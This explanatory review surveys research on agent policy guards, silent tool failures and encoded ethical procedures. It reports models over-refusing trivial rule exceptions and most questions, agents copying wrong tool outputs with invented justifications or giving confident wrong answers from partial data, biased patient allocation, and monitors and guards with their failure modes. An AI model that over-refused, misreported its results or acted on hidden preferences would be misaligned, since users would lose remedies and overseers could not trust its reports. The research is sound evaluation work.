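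The guard stopped every early refund, but the agent did not always go on to pay a valid one. In the Skilder set-up, the guard blocked a refund in 12 runs, and the agent later completed the steps and paid a valid refund in only eight of them. The blocks were correct, but a customer in one of the other four runs could have been left without the remedy the policy provides. With only 30 runs per set-up, the small differences in completion could easily be due to chance.

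A second scenario shows that a call can be within a limit and still be wrong. A customer asked for a $1,200 refund, the agent's limit was $500, and the correct response was to escalate. In the Skilder set-up, the agent never paid more than $500 in 60 runs, but in nine it paid $500 without the customer's agreement to accept that amount instead. The guard enforced the limit but had no rule about partial refunds.

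### How often a guard interrupts harmless actions

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, measured false alarms directly. The agents in this study write software instead of serving customers, and the guard checks whether a proposed action would, for example, permanently delete data or reveal a password. Beno's company, Agent Approve, builds the guard.

The study tested 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question without generating text, and two general language models. The models checked invented tool calls against 23 rules that could block an action or require the user's approval. The false-alarm rate was the share of 252 harmless actions that triggered at least one rule.

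When each rule was only a one-sentence definition, the eight leading models interrupted 12–32% of the harmless actions and detected 85–90% of the hazards. When the rules also included examples and counterexamples, the same models interrupted about 4–12% of the harmless actions and detected at least 97% of the hazards. For Jev 1.14, which Beno's company chose as its main model, the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

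False alarms accumulate because every action has to pass every rule. With definitions alone, Jev's false-alarm rate was 2.49% per rule. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 23 rules would be 1 − (1 − 0.0249)²³, or about 44%. The actual rate was lower, at 30.6%, probably because false alarms tended to fall on the same actions. A company that adds rules one at a time, each with a low false-alarm rate, can therefore end up with a guard that interrupts a large share of ordinary work.

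Language models wrote the test cases and the labels, using a rulebook more detailed than the one-sentence definitions. Some of the "false alarms" may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague rule, which supports the advice to spell out what a rule includes and excludes. Because the test was built this way, the rates also may not carry over to a company's real workload, and they are even less likely to carry over to customer service.

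### When the guard is wrong about a customer

A guard is most useful against forbidden actions that it can identify from reliable records. If the rule is correctly encoded, ordinary code will stop Ben's cancellation on every run, however persistently he asks. Even a guard that uses a language model can resist some pressure. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their requests, GPT-5.4 handled 21 of 24 forbidden requests correctly in all four attempts with PolicyGuard, and 18 without it.

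The same consistency means that a guard repeats any mistake in its rules. Kang and colleagues checked PolicyGuard's generated checklist against the airline policy and found that it gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. Their guard also receives the original policy, so it might detect the conflict. A guard that ran only the compiled rule would apply the wrong allowance to all of these travellers.

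Neither system catches errors that involve no tool call. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGuard cannot detect when an agent wrongly fails to act, and PolicyGuard does not check promises made only in words.

For a customer, a wrongful block has the same effect as a wrongful refusal by an employee. If Chloe really is ill and the guard rejects her cancellation, she loses the value of a ticket that her insurance should have covered. The airline's log may record her case as a prevented violation, so a manager who monitors only violations would see the guard's mistake as a success. Coding tools can ask the user to approve a blocked action, but an airline customer cannot approve her own cancellation.

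The airline should therefore treat a block that ends a customer's request as a refusal. It can record which rule fired and which facts the guard used, and give the customer a way to reach someone who can overrule the block. Staff can review a sample of both blocked and allowed calls and use the results to improve the guard. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes training a guard on the violations it missed and the compliant calls it wrongly blocked.

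## Tools that return wrong answers without an error message

A guard checks what an agent proposes to do, often using facts from other tools. If the airline's booking tool wrongly reports that Ben has a business-class ticket, a correctly encoded guard will let the agent cancel it. The agent is also unlikely to notice the error, because the wrong record looks just like a correct one.

A tool that used to work can start returning wrong answers while still reporting success. A benefits calculator may apply last year's income limits because nobody updated the table. A laboratory may switch its cholesterol results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, so that 200 becomes about 5.2, and a risk calculator built for the old unit will then treat the patient as having almost no cholesterol. A search for unpaid invoices from March may return unpaid invoices from every month because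 the database didn't recognise the filter. A tool may return only the first 50 entries of a patient's record and omit the penicillin allergy at entry 63.

### The broken calculator

Early research on tool use mostly treated choosing the right tool as the main difficulty. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether models notice when a tool is wrong in *Tools Fail*. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with the output of a broken calculator. If the right answer was 25, the calculator might change a digit (21), add or remove digits (205) or flip the sign (−25).

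With the broken calculator, accuracy fell as much as 47% below accuracy with no calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it.

One short disclaimer in the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 84% for Cohere's Command-R+. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%. Giving the model a confidence score or a checklist (is the sign right, is the size right?) worked about as well.

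Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject results, half of which were now correct. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the results correctly. Once warned, the smaller models began to reject many correct results too.

A calculator is unusually easy for a model to check, because the model can do the sum itself. When a tool returns the date a customer's parcel arrived, the model cannot work out the date from general knowledge, so it can only judge whether the date looks plausible.

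### Results with and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice faults partway through a longer job. The 24 tasks were set in simulated environments for trading, travel booking, file management and similar work. The six models were a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of three families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen).

In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected an argument's name. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned an altered value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. The analysis covers 1,694 trials, because in the others the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

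A separate language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgements matched a human's in 86% of a checked sample.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents reported a problem with 58.8% of the silently wrong results, but also with 26.8% of the correct ones (last row), so some of the apparent catches would have happened whatever the tool returned. If an agent really notices a share d of the wrong values and flags the rest as often as it flags correct ones, then d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, so d is about 0.44.

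The false-alarm rate also affects how useful an agent's flags are. If one tool result in a hundred is wrong, then out of 10,000 results, an agent with these rates would flag about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 2% of its flags would point to a real fault, and an employee who had to check them all would soon stop taking them seriously.

The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered from the faults about equally often. With only three pairs of models, this is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but a company has no grounds from this result to assume that the reasoning version is safer.

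### Looking for an error and repairing it

An agent that suspects a wrong value still has to find the right one and use it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately, in conditions closer to a real business than those in the other experiments. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent, used nine workflows already running on an internal e-commerce platform, with inputs from production logs. The workflows included recommending products and coaching the hosts of live shopping broadcasts.

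The team replaced one value with a plausible wrong one at each of 167 points in these workflows. In a hypothetical example of how such an error could arise, a user watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profile tool lists the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports". Each of ten models continued from the same recorded history, once with the correct value, once with the wrong value and once with a visible failure.

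The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the value was correct, but only 28% to 40% when it was wrong. When the step failed visibly, they completed 51% to 56%, so every model did better with no value than with a wrong one. They explicitly identified the value as wrong in only 21% to 34% of runs.

Calling the original tool again would usually have helped, because repeated calls were designed to bypass the planted error. Agents did this in only 147 of 1,575 runs. When agents noticed the problem, they completed 65.5% of the tasks if they called the tool again and 38.7% if they did not. Some of that gap may arise because agents were more likely to repeat the call in easier cases.

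Even when agents recovered a value, they did not always use it correctly in the final answer. One agent reconstructed the correct timestamps for a broadcast, then redefined the period in question and picked the wrong comment. Another retrieved two topics and merged them, although it had been told to choose one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to consider verifying it before use. All three models tested with this prompt detected more errors and repeated more calls, but completed at most modestly more tasks. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeated calls, while Claude Opus 4.8 detected more errors but completed no more tasks. The team concludes that it is easier to make agents look for errors than to make them repair the errors they find.

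Agents detected wrong numbers most often. They did worst when the wrong value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, completing only 14% of those tasks. Such a category doesn't look wrong on its own, so an agent has to compare it with all the other information about the customer. Some wrong numbers also didn't affect the decision. For example, if the threshold is 60 seconds, an average viewing time of 64 seconds leads to the same decision as one of 77.

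### Confident answers from incomplete data

Missing data is especially likely to mislead an agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, using nine kinds of introduced fault, most of which produced error messages. Over 2,100 runs, the share ending in a confident wrong answer ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

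The kind of fault affected how often agents gave confident wrong answers more than the choice of model did. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents gave such answers in 15.3% of runs and in most of the others said that they had no result. When a tool returned only part of the data, the rate rose to 38.3%. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows.

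Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications, which is a harsh word for that one, because the agent only added up the rows it received. But a manager who relied on the total would be just as badly misled. The 38.3% may be too low, because this fault left the tool's output unchanged in more than a quarter of the runs where it fired.

In another test, the researchers made the same call fail in each run but varied what it returned. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. Agents evidently treat plausible partial data as complete. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

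Written reasoning gave some protection against confident wrong answers, which rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in text before acting. This doesn't contradict Kraishan, who compared different versions of a model family rather than the same models with and without written reasoning.

### Ignored filters in public databases

Researchers planted the faults in all of these experiments. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) also looked for existing silent faults in 15 public research services. They used the services' APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data from another.

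They first asked each service for a count, once with no filter and once with the correct filter. They then repeated the filtered request with two or three plausible but wrong filter names, as an agent might if it guessed or if the documentation contained a mistake. Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148, which is 691 times the correct count of 4,225. The other five services rejected the wrong names with an error.

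Three services also ignored a filter whose value contained a typing error, such as a malformed date. The team could test whether 14 of the services returned as many records as requested, and six returned fewer without warning. In total, 11 of the 15 services had at least one silent fault.

Sending a wrong filter name is strictly the caller's mistake, but the agent can correct it if the service rejects the call. If the service ignores the wrong name instead, the agent gets a wrong answer.

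### Checking a tool against itself

Nobody can detect an ignored filter by looking at the count alone, since 120 is as believable as 30. Dip and colleagues therefore built SilentGuard, which tests tool results in the harness. It relies on invariants, relationships that must hold whenever a tool works correctly. For counts, the invariant is:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

N is the number of matching records. In an invented example, a housing office asks how many urgent applications come from families. The harness sends two more queries and adds up the results.

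| Query | Working tool | Tool that ignores "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Family and urgent | 30 | 120 |
| Family and not urgent | 90 | 120 |
| Family | 120 | 120 |

With the working tool, 30 + 90 = 120, so the count passes. With the faulty tool, 120 + 120 is not 120, so at least one of the three counts must be wrong. The harness can detect this error without being given the right answer, 30. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the query, because a tool might ignore any of them.

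The check misses any fault that keeps the counts consistent with one another. If a search for "flat" also counts every "flatshare", the matching and non-matching records still add up to the total. An outdated copy of the database also passes, because last month's urgent and non-urgent applications add up to last month's total. The check also does not detect a condition that the agent left out of its query.

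Checking that the urgent and non-urgent counts add up to the total can also raise false alarms. If ten of 120 family applications have no urgency recorded, a correct tool might return 30 urgent and 80 non-urgent. The counts can also fail to add up if new applications arrive between queries.

When a tool returns a list, the harness can check whether every record matches the filter and whether the number of records equals the reported total. The second check would expose a list cut off at 50 records if the tool still gives the total as 80. To catch a changed unit, the harness could check whether the value falls within a realistic range.

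### Warning the agent, letting it abstain and withholding the result

Dip and colleagues tested what agents do with this evidence. They built a catalogue of 400 invented records and asked seven openly available models how many records matched two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the catalogue returned the same wrong count every time the agent asked, except when the fault happened to leave the count correct.

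| Set-up, with a faulty tool | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Prompt urging caution and allowing "cannot be determined", no check | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% |
| Check, with a warning to the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Check, with a warning and the same prompt | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| SilentGuard, which withholds the failed count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

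The warning alone did little to prevent wrong answers, though the agents noticed it. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. They still gave a number, probably in part because the task asked for one. The scoring treats a count with a clear caveat as simply wrong. The caveat might alert a person who read it, but not a program that used only the number.

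When agents that received the warning were also allowed to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. The added prompt also urged caution, so the permission may not account for the whole drop. But without the check, the same prompt made almost no difference, because the agents had no reason to doubt a particular count. The effect varied widely by model, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%.

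SilentGuard takes the decision away from the model. It repeats a failed call once, and if the second result also fails, it hides the count from the agent. It also rejects any final answer that does not come from a checked query. With SilentGuard, each model gave a wrong count in at most 4% of runs. When the tool worked, accuracy was 84.9% with or without the check.

It matters whether the harness removes a count that fails the check. When the harness accepted only counts that passed but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, because agents often tried different queries until one passed and then reported its count.

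Newer models also need SilentGuard's check. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three OpenAI models tested, gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs. A warning with permission to abstain cut this rate to 2.3%, but the other two models, Terra and Luna, still gave wrong counts in 35.9% and 45.1% of runs. With SilentGuard, no model's rate exceeded 1.4%.

SilentGuard lowers the error rate by declining to answer some questions, which leaves the user without a count in those cases. If a quarter of calls were faulty, the team estimates that SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, agents would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. A benefits office that can pass unanswered cases to staff may well prefer SilentGuard, but a shop estimating demand for headphones might not.

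Another version tried to repair wrong counts by recalculating them through other queries. It recovered many correct counts for the faults its designers had planned for, but on six new kinds of fault it released 49 wrong repairs marked as verified. On these new faults, SilentGuard withheld the count whenever its check failed, but the check missed some of them, and 24.5% of all its results were still wrong.

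### Prompts, monitors and checks compared

Asking an agent to be careful works best when it can verify the result from information it already has, as with a sum. In a test with two Claude models, Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result, and the models detected silent faults no more often than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. Confident wrong answers became less common overall, but on partial data their rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent with no sign that its data is incomplete has no reason to apply the instruction.

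Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor, a second, stronger language model that watches the agent and can ask it to revise its work. Code checks whether the figures in the final answer appear in the tool results or follow from them. Across all faults, the monitor reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. On partial data, it reduced confident wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor began to supervise the agent's steps only after an error appeared, and a total based on half the rows passes the code check because it matches the rows the agent received.

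A monitor needs evidence from outside the conversation, and the harness has to act on its verdict. Dip and colleagues used one model to judge the counts in their catalogue test in four ways:

| What the judging model received | Harness passed its verdict to the agent as advice | Harness blocked results it distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's response only | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| The response and the results of the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

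Telling the agent to run the extra queries itself was no substitute. With that instruction, the three GPT-5.6 models gave few wrong counts, but their accuracy with a working tool fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions.

Repeating every call helps only if the fault is temporary. In another benchmark, ToolMaze, repetition was the best remedy for faults that affected a single call, but it did not help when a tool ignored filters. It also duplicated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run. A company should therefore repeat only calls that look something up, or make sure that a repeated payment request cannot charge the customer again.

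The simplest remedy was to turn the silent fault into an error message. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real services with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a check, 89.8% of answers were wrong. A small program that rejected any filter name missing from the service's published list reduced wrong answers to 21.0%, and the full SilentGuard did no better. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, because agents that received an error could usually fix the call. Dip and colleagues recommend that tool suppliers build this check into the tool itself.

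Checking filter names doesn't catch a valid filter with a badly formatted value. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong despite the name check. SilentGuard also tested whether changing the date changed the count, which reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, mostly because the agents declined to answer.

### Laboratory faults and faults in institutions

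The ignored filters show that silent faults exist in working services, but these faults were found in research databases, not benefits systems, and the team deliberately used wrong filter names. None of these experiments measures how often an agent in a clinic or a public office would encounter a silent fault.

The planted faults were often easier to recover from than real ones. In Kraishan's tests, each fault occurred once and the tool then worked normally. In RITE, a repeated call could recover the right value. But the mapping errors behind the faulty QRISK2 scores would have produced the same wrong score each time a doctor repeated the calculation.

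Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values from their benchmark because the agent would have had no evidence that a value was old. In institutions, outdated values may be among the most common silent faults, since income limits, drug lists and prices change regularly. A tool supplier could include the table's date in every result, which would let the harness reject results from an expired table.

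A deployer can also test its tools separately from the agent. A benefits office could run the calculator every morning on twenty invented households whose entitlements staff had worked out by hand from the current legislation. An outdated limit or a changed unit would produce a mismatch before any applicant received a decision. The same test could also expose a wrongly encoded rule if the households covered every exception in the law. An invariant check would miss such an error if the code applied the rule consistently.

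## Tools that encode an ethical procedure

A benefits office can test its calculator on invented households because the law specifies what each should receive. Some decisions have no correct answer to test against. If a hospital has one place left in a home-monitoring programme and two patients who need it equally, no statute or published formula determines who gets it. An agent told to choose will still pick one, possibly for reasons the hospital never adopted and would not defend. An encoded ethical procedure is meant to replace that hidden choice with steps that people have agreed on and can examine.

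### Two patients with the same need

For *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (2026), Gandhi and Balas gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 pairs of invented patients in October 2025. The model had to choose one patient in each pair to receive a scarce resource, such as an early specialist appointment or money from a hospital's foundation. The prompt stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, but they differed in at least two of eight other characteristics, including race, age, occupation, dress and donations to the hospital.

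The table shows the estimated chance that the model would choose a patient over someone who differed only in the characteristic listed. If the characteristic had no effect on the model's choice, the chance would be 50%.

| Patient | Compared with | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 47.4% |
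| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of the institution's leadership | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status professional | Hourly or service worker | 30.5% |

These figures average over both orders of presentation because the model chose the first patient in 76.6% of pairs. A clinic that used the model and listed its patients alphabetically would therefore favour people whose names come early in the alphabet.

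Hospitals have often favoured donors and well-connected patients, whereas the model favoured patients without those advantages. One could defend part of this using ethical theories that give priority to people whom society has treated badly. But the model also slightly favoured hourly workers over unemployed people, which fits those theories poorly. Gandhi and Balas are mainly concerned that nobody specified these trade-offs or can review them.

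The experiment probably overstates the effect in practice. The model could not propose a lottery or pass the decision to a person, so even a slight preference could break the tie. Real patients are also rarely equal in every clinical respect, and the results come from one model tested on a single day.

### Five models and sixty dilemmas

A hospital's choice of model can also affect the advice it gets. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. They gave each dilemma three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

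On average, two models gave the same answer 79.0% of the time. Most answers were "no", so two models would agree about 53% of the time by chance. All five models answered 59 of the cases, and in 27 of those their answers were not all the same.

Much of this disagreement came from Llama, which approved 16.7% of the actions, while the other models approved 38.9% to 44.4%. Only its differences from them were statistically significant. Llama was the sole dissenter in 13 of the 27 disagreements. In the other 14, about a quarter of all cases, the four larger models disagreed among themselves.

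Each model gave the same answer all three times in at least 85% of cases, so rerunning a model would rarely reveal the problem. Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. The researchers compared the models' reasons in seven of the cases where all five answered "no", and the main justification differed materially in two.

The study cannot show which model gave the better advice because it has no reference answers, and none of the three researchers who prepared the cases was a trained ethicist. The median dilemma is 18 words long, so the models never had to find the ethically important fact in a long patient record.

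### GRACE and the patient in the park

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, trace such problems to the design of ordinary agents. A single model weighs what would work and what would be right in one step, so nobody can see which consideration decided the matter. Their design, GRACE, divides the work among three parts:

1. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, using formal logic.
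2. A decision-making module, which can be a language model, chooses a specific action of a permitted kind.
3. A guard checks that the chosen action really is of a permitted kind, and blocks it otherwise.

A "moral advisor", either a single overseer or an expert committee, watches the results and corrects the rules. For each correction, the advisor identifies what the agent did, what it should have done and why.

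The rules are defaults, which means that each one holds unless a stronger one defeats it. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an invented therapy assistant, while making clear that they do not endorse a hasty use of AI in therapy. It starts with two rules:

- If information is private, protect it.
- If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. (This rule outranks the first.)

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The first rule applies because his location is private, and the second does not because he has expressed no wish. The moral module derives that the assistant must protect his location. Sending help would reveal where he is, so the assistant does nothing. The guard allows this because no private information has leaked.

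The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a third rule requiring such reports and ranks it above the privacy rule, which had produced the wrong result. If the same message arrives again, the assistant will report the risk.

In the next case, the patient sends the same message and adds a plea not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Reporting harm outranks privacy, but reporting harm and following the patient's wish are not ranked against each other. The moral module therefore permits both calling for help and respecting the plea, and the decision-making module picks one. The guard can check that a call goes to an emergency service's number, but it has no basis for blocking a decision to respect the plea.

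The hardest choice is therefore left to the opaque model that the design was supposed to constrain. The advisor can close the gap by ranking the two rules, and anyone can read that change, unlike a change made by retraining a model. But the advisor learns of a gap only when a case exposes it. If the assistant had been in use, it would have left a suicidal patient without help before the first correction was made. A committee would need to work through many invented cases before any patient used the system.

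The logic also runs only after the message has been classified. "I will hurt myself" is clear, but a patient might write "I can't do this any more". Deciding whether that makes harm foreseeable takes clinical and moral judgement, and the third rule applies only if the moral module judges correctly.

Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept programs, one of them for language models, but give no measurements. They plan to test how reliably the full system follows its rules, how much performance it loses and whether real overseers can supply useful corrections. Nobody has yet compared the system's decisions with those of therapists or ethicists.

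### ProEthica and the engineers' precedents

Professions such as engineering have codes of ethics and committees that publish their decisions. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a system that helps such committees compare a new case with the code and with earlier rulings. A language model breaks the written case into nine types of component, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints. An ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines these types and how they relate, limits what the model can enter. The system then looks for precedents with similar components.

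Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on a case about an engineer's use of AI, which the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers had already decided. The model extracted more than 130 items in three passes. The user reviewed each pass and in total edited five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal link. The system identified conflicts, such as the one between timely delivery and proper validation, listed alternatives open to the engineer, such as hiring a specialist, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

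A committee member can trace each item to its source and argue that a precedent doesn't fit. However, some items are close to verdicts. One is "Engineer lacks AI competence", and the system links a lack of competence to the violation of an obligation. An engineer who disputes the finding would have to challenge that entry, because the finding follows easily once the entry is in the record.

The demonstration gives no accuracy figures. The case text also contained the board's analysis and conclusions, so the example cannot show whether the system would have reached them from the facts alone. An earlier paper, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025), reported that in preliminary tests on the society's cases, its system found relevant precedents and matched professional standards better than a language model alone. The paper gave no numbers, and the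 comparison with experts' annotations was still in preparation. Rauch intends the system to assist human judgement, not replace it.

### What an ethics tool computes

Programmers have also published ethics tools that any agent can call. One is wemake.cx's *Ethical Reasoning MCP Server*, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server offers five approaches, each with a different focus: utilitarianism (an action's consequences), deontology (duties and rights), virtue ethics (what a person of good character would do), care ethics (relationships) and social contract theory (fair terms of agreement).

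One example in its documentation concerns intensive-care beds during a pandemic. The proposed action is to give younger patients priority over elderly ones, and the agent requests a utilitarian and a social-contract analysis with a confidence of 0.7. The work divides as follows:

| Part of the analysis | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The agent |
| Proposed action | The agent |
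| Choice of theories | The agent, from the list of five |
| Confidence, from 0 to 1 | The agent |
| Check that the inputs are present and valid | The server |
| Guidance for each theory | The server |
| Weighing the theories against each other | The agent or a person |

The documentation gives one sample of guidance, for a different case about layoffs, which begins "Consider total expected benefits...". The set-up instructions don't connect the server to a language model or a source of data, so it most likely returns general reminders of this kind and can't estimate how many patients would survive under each policy. The server accepts the example call even though the call doesn't mention survival rates or the number of beds. If the agent left out that some of the older patients had a better prognosis, the server could not detect the omission.

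The server returns the agent's confidence figure unchanged. A manager who sees "0.7" beside a completed ethical analysis might mistake it for the tool's assessment, but the agent chose the number before the analysis began.

A checklist can still be useful, since a reminder about duties might lead an agent to notice a promise it had overlooked. But the documentation reports no test of whether the tool improves decisions. wemake.cx describes the tool as a decision aid, acknowledges that the analysis depends heavily on how the scenario is described, and leaves it to people to reconcile the theories. Yet it also suggests instructing the model to combine the theories itself and make a clear recommendation.

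Another tool, the *Ethics Filter Framework (EFF)*, evaluates more of the case itself. It sends the description of a planned software feature to a second language model, which rates the feature against a fixed rubric for utility, fairness, privacy, explainability and safety, and gives a reason for each rating. The tool can also log the original text, the model and the ratings, so a reviewer can later see what it assessed. Logging is off by default, and if writing to the log fails, the rating goes ahead without a record.

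The filter can also grade how serious a problem is, but only in the context the caller describes. A privacy problem may therefore get a lower grade if the caller describes the product as a "casual chat tool" than if the caller mentions patients' medical histories. The published tests check that the software works, but none compares the grades with human judgement.

### One cent over the limit

Telling a model which moral theory to use may have little effect on what it decides. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) gave people and models ten scenarios, each with a simple rule and a request to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% bought the flour, while the models nearly always refused.

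The 303 participants, all in the United States, adjusted their answers to the size of the violation. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6% refused the order, but when the customer lived 0.01 miles outside, 59.6% approved it. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025, mostly refused at any distance, though Google's were the most flexible.

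The researchers then told four of the models to reason as consequentialists, deontologists or virtue ethicists. The models used the vocabulary of the assigned theory but still mostly refused. As a consequentialist, GPT-4o declined to buy the flour because the friend might be upset at the breach of the budget. It ignored the more obvious consequence, that the friend would have no flour for the cake. Consequentialism requires considering outcomes but doesn't specify how much each one matters. An agent that receives a similar reminder from an ethics tool could easily make the same kind of mistake.

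Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly, while training on people's answers worked much better. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the model and the participants refused an exception.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
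| Explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' conclusion that explanations were critical holds only for GPT-4o. That model improved more from 50 explanations per scenario than from 303 bare answers, though the two tests covered slightly different sets of scenarios. Gemini learned from 303 examples of each kind and did somewhat better with the bare answers. Both models applied what they learned to new scenarios.

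The participants' answers are also a questionable standard for an institution. When a family's income was one dollar above the limit for a welfare benefit, 79.1% of participants approved the benefit at once. An official who did the same might be breaking the law, and should probably instead escalate the case to someone who can waive the limit. The researchers accept that professionals may follow policies more closely than lay people and that strictness is sometimes right.

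This kind of training also weakens accountability, because the trained model contains no written exception that a refused customer could read and dispute. A company could encode one, such as "ignore any excess below 1%", but it would have to think of the exception first, and would face the same problem with an excess of 1.01%.

### The dispute over encoding ethics

Jahn and colleagues argue that explicit rules let people understand a decision, contest it and correct the procedure for later cases. Suppose a hospital rates each patient's need and expected benefit from 0 to 10 and combines the two ratings into a score. Omar has the greater need, while Lena would benefit more.

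| Patient | Need | Benefit | Score if need counts 70% | Score if need counts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Lena | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

With need weighted at 70%, Omar gets the place. Lena can see why she lost and ask the hospital why need counts for so much. If the hospital changes the weight, the change applies to everyone. A patient who lost out in GPT-5's choices could do none of this, because nothing shows how much weight the model gave to donors and executives, or why.

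Critics reply that the dispute is over the weights and ratings, not the arithmetic. The outcome changes when the weight on need falls below 60%, and no ethical calculation shows that the weight should be 70% rather than 50%. The outcome depends just as much on the ratings. If the agent rates Lena's need at 7 instead of 6, her score at the 70% weight rises to 7.3 and she gets the place. An agent that disfavours executives could lower Lena's need rating because she runs a bank, and the record would show only a correct sum. Gandhi and Balas warn that stable scores can make such a preference look objective, and a reviewer may defer to a finished score.

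Defenders can answer that someone has to describe the case and weigh the considerations even without a procedure. A procedure at least divides the judgement into separate entries. A second doctor can rate Lena's need without seeing the first rating, which is easier than assessing an unexplained preference for Omar.

The hospital can also remove irrelevant details, such as donor status, before the model reads the file, and test whether the model's recommendation changes when only a social detail changes. Gandhi and Balas recommend both. Removal works well for donations, which should never matter. Age is harder because it can affect a patient's prognosis, so removing it could make the ratings less accurate.

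*MOREBENCH* (2025) partly answers the objection that nobody can test an ethical procedure when there is no agreed right answer, because it grades a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. Its 53 experts, most with doctorates, helped produce 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. One kind of criterion is whether the reasoning identifies a particular interest at stake. In a check on 30 cases, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sides received similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. The criteria can therefore be used to identify good reasoning on either side. However, one expert sets the criteria's weights and another reviews them, so part of the disagreement about the right answer becomes disagreement about the weights.

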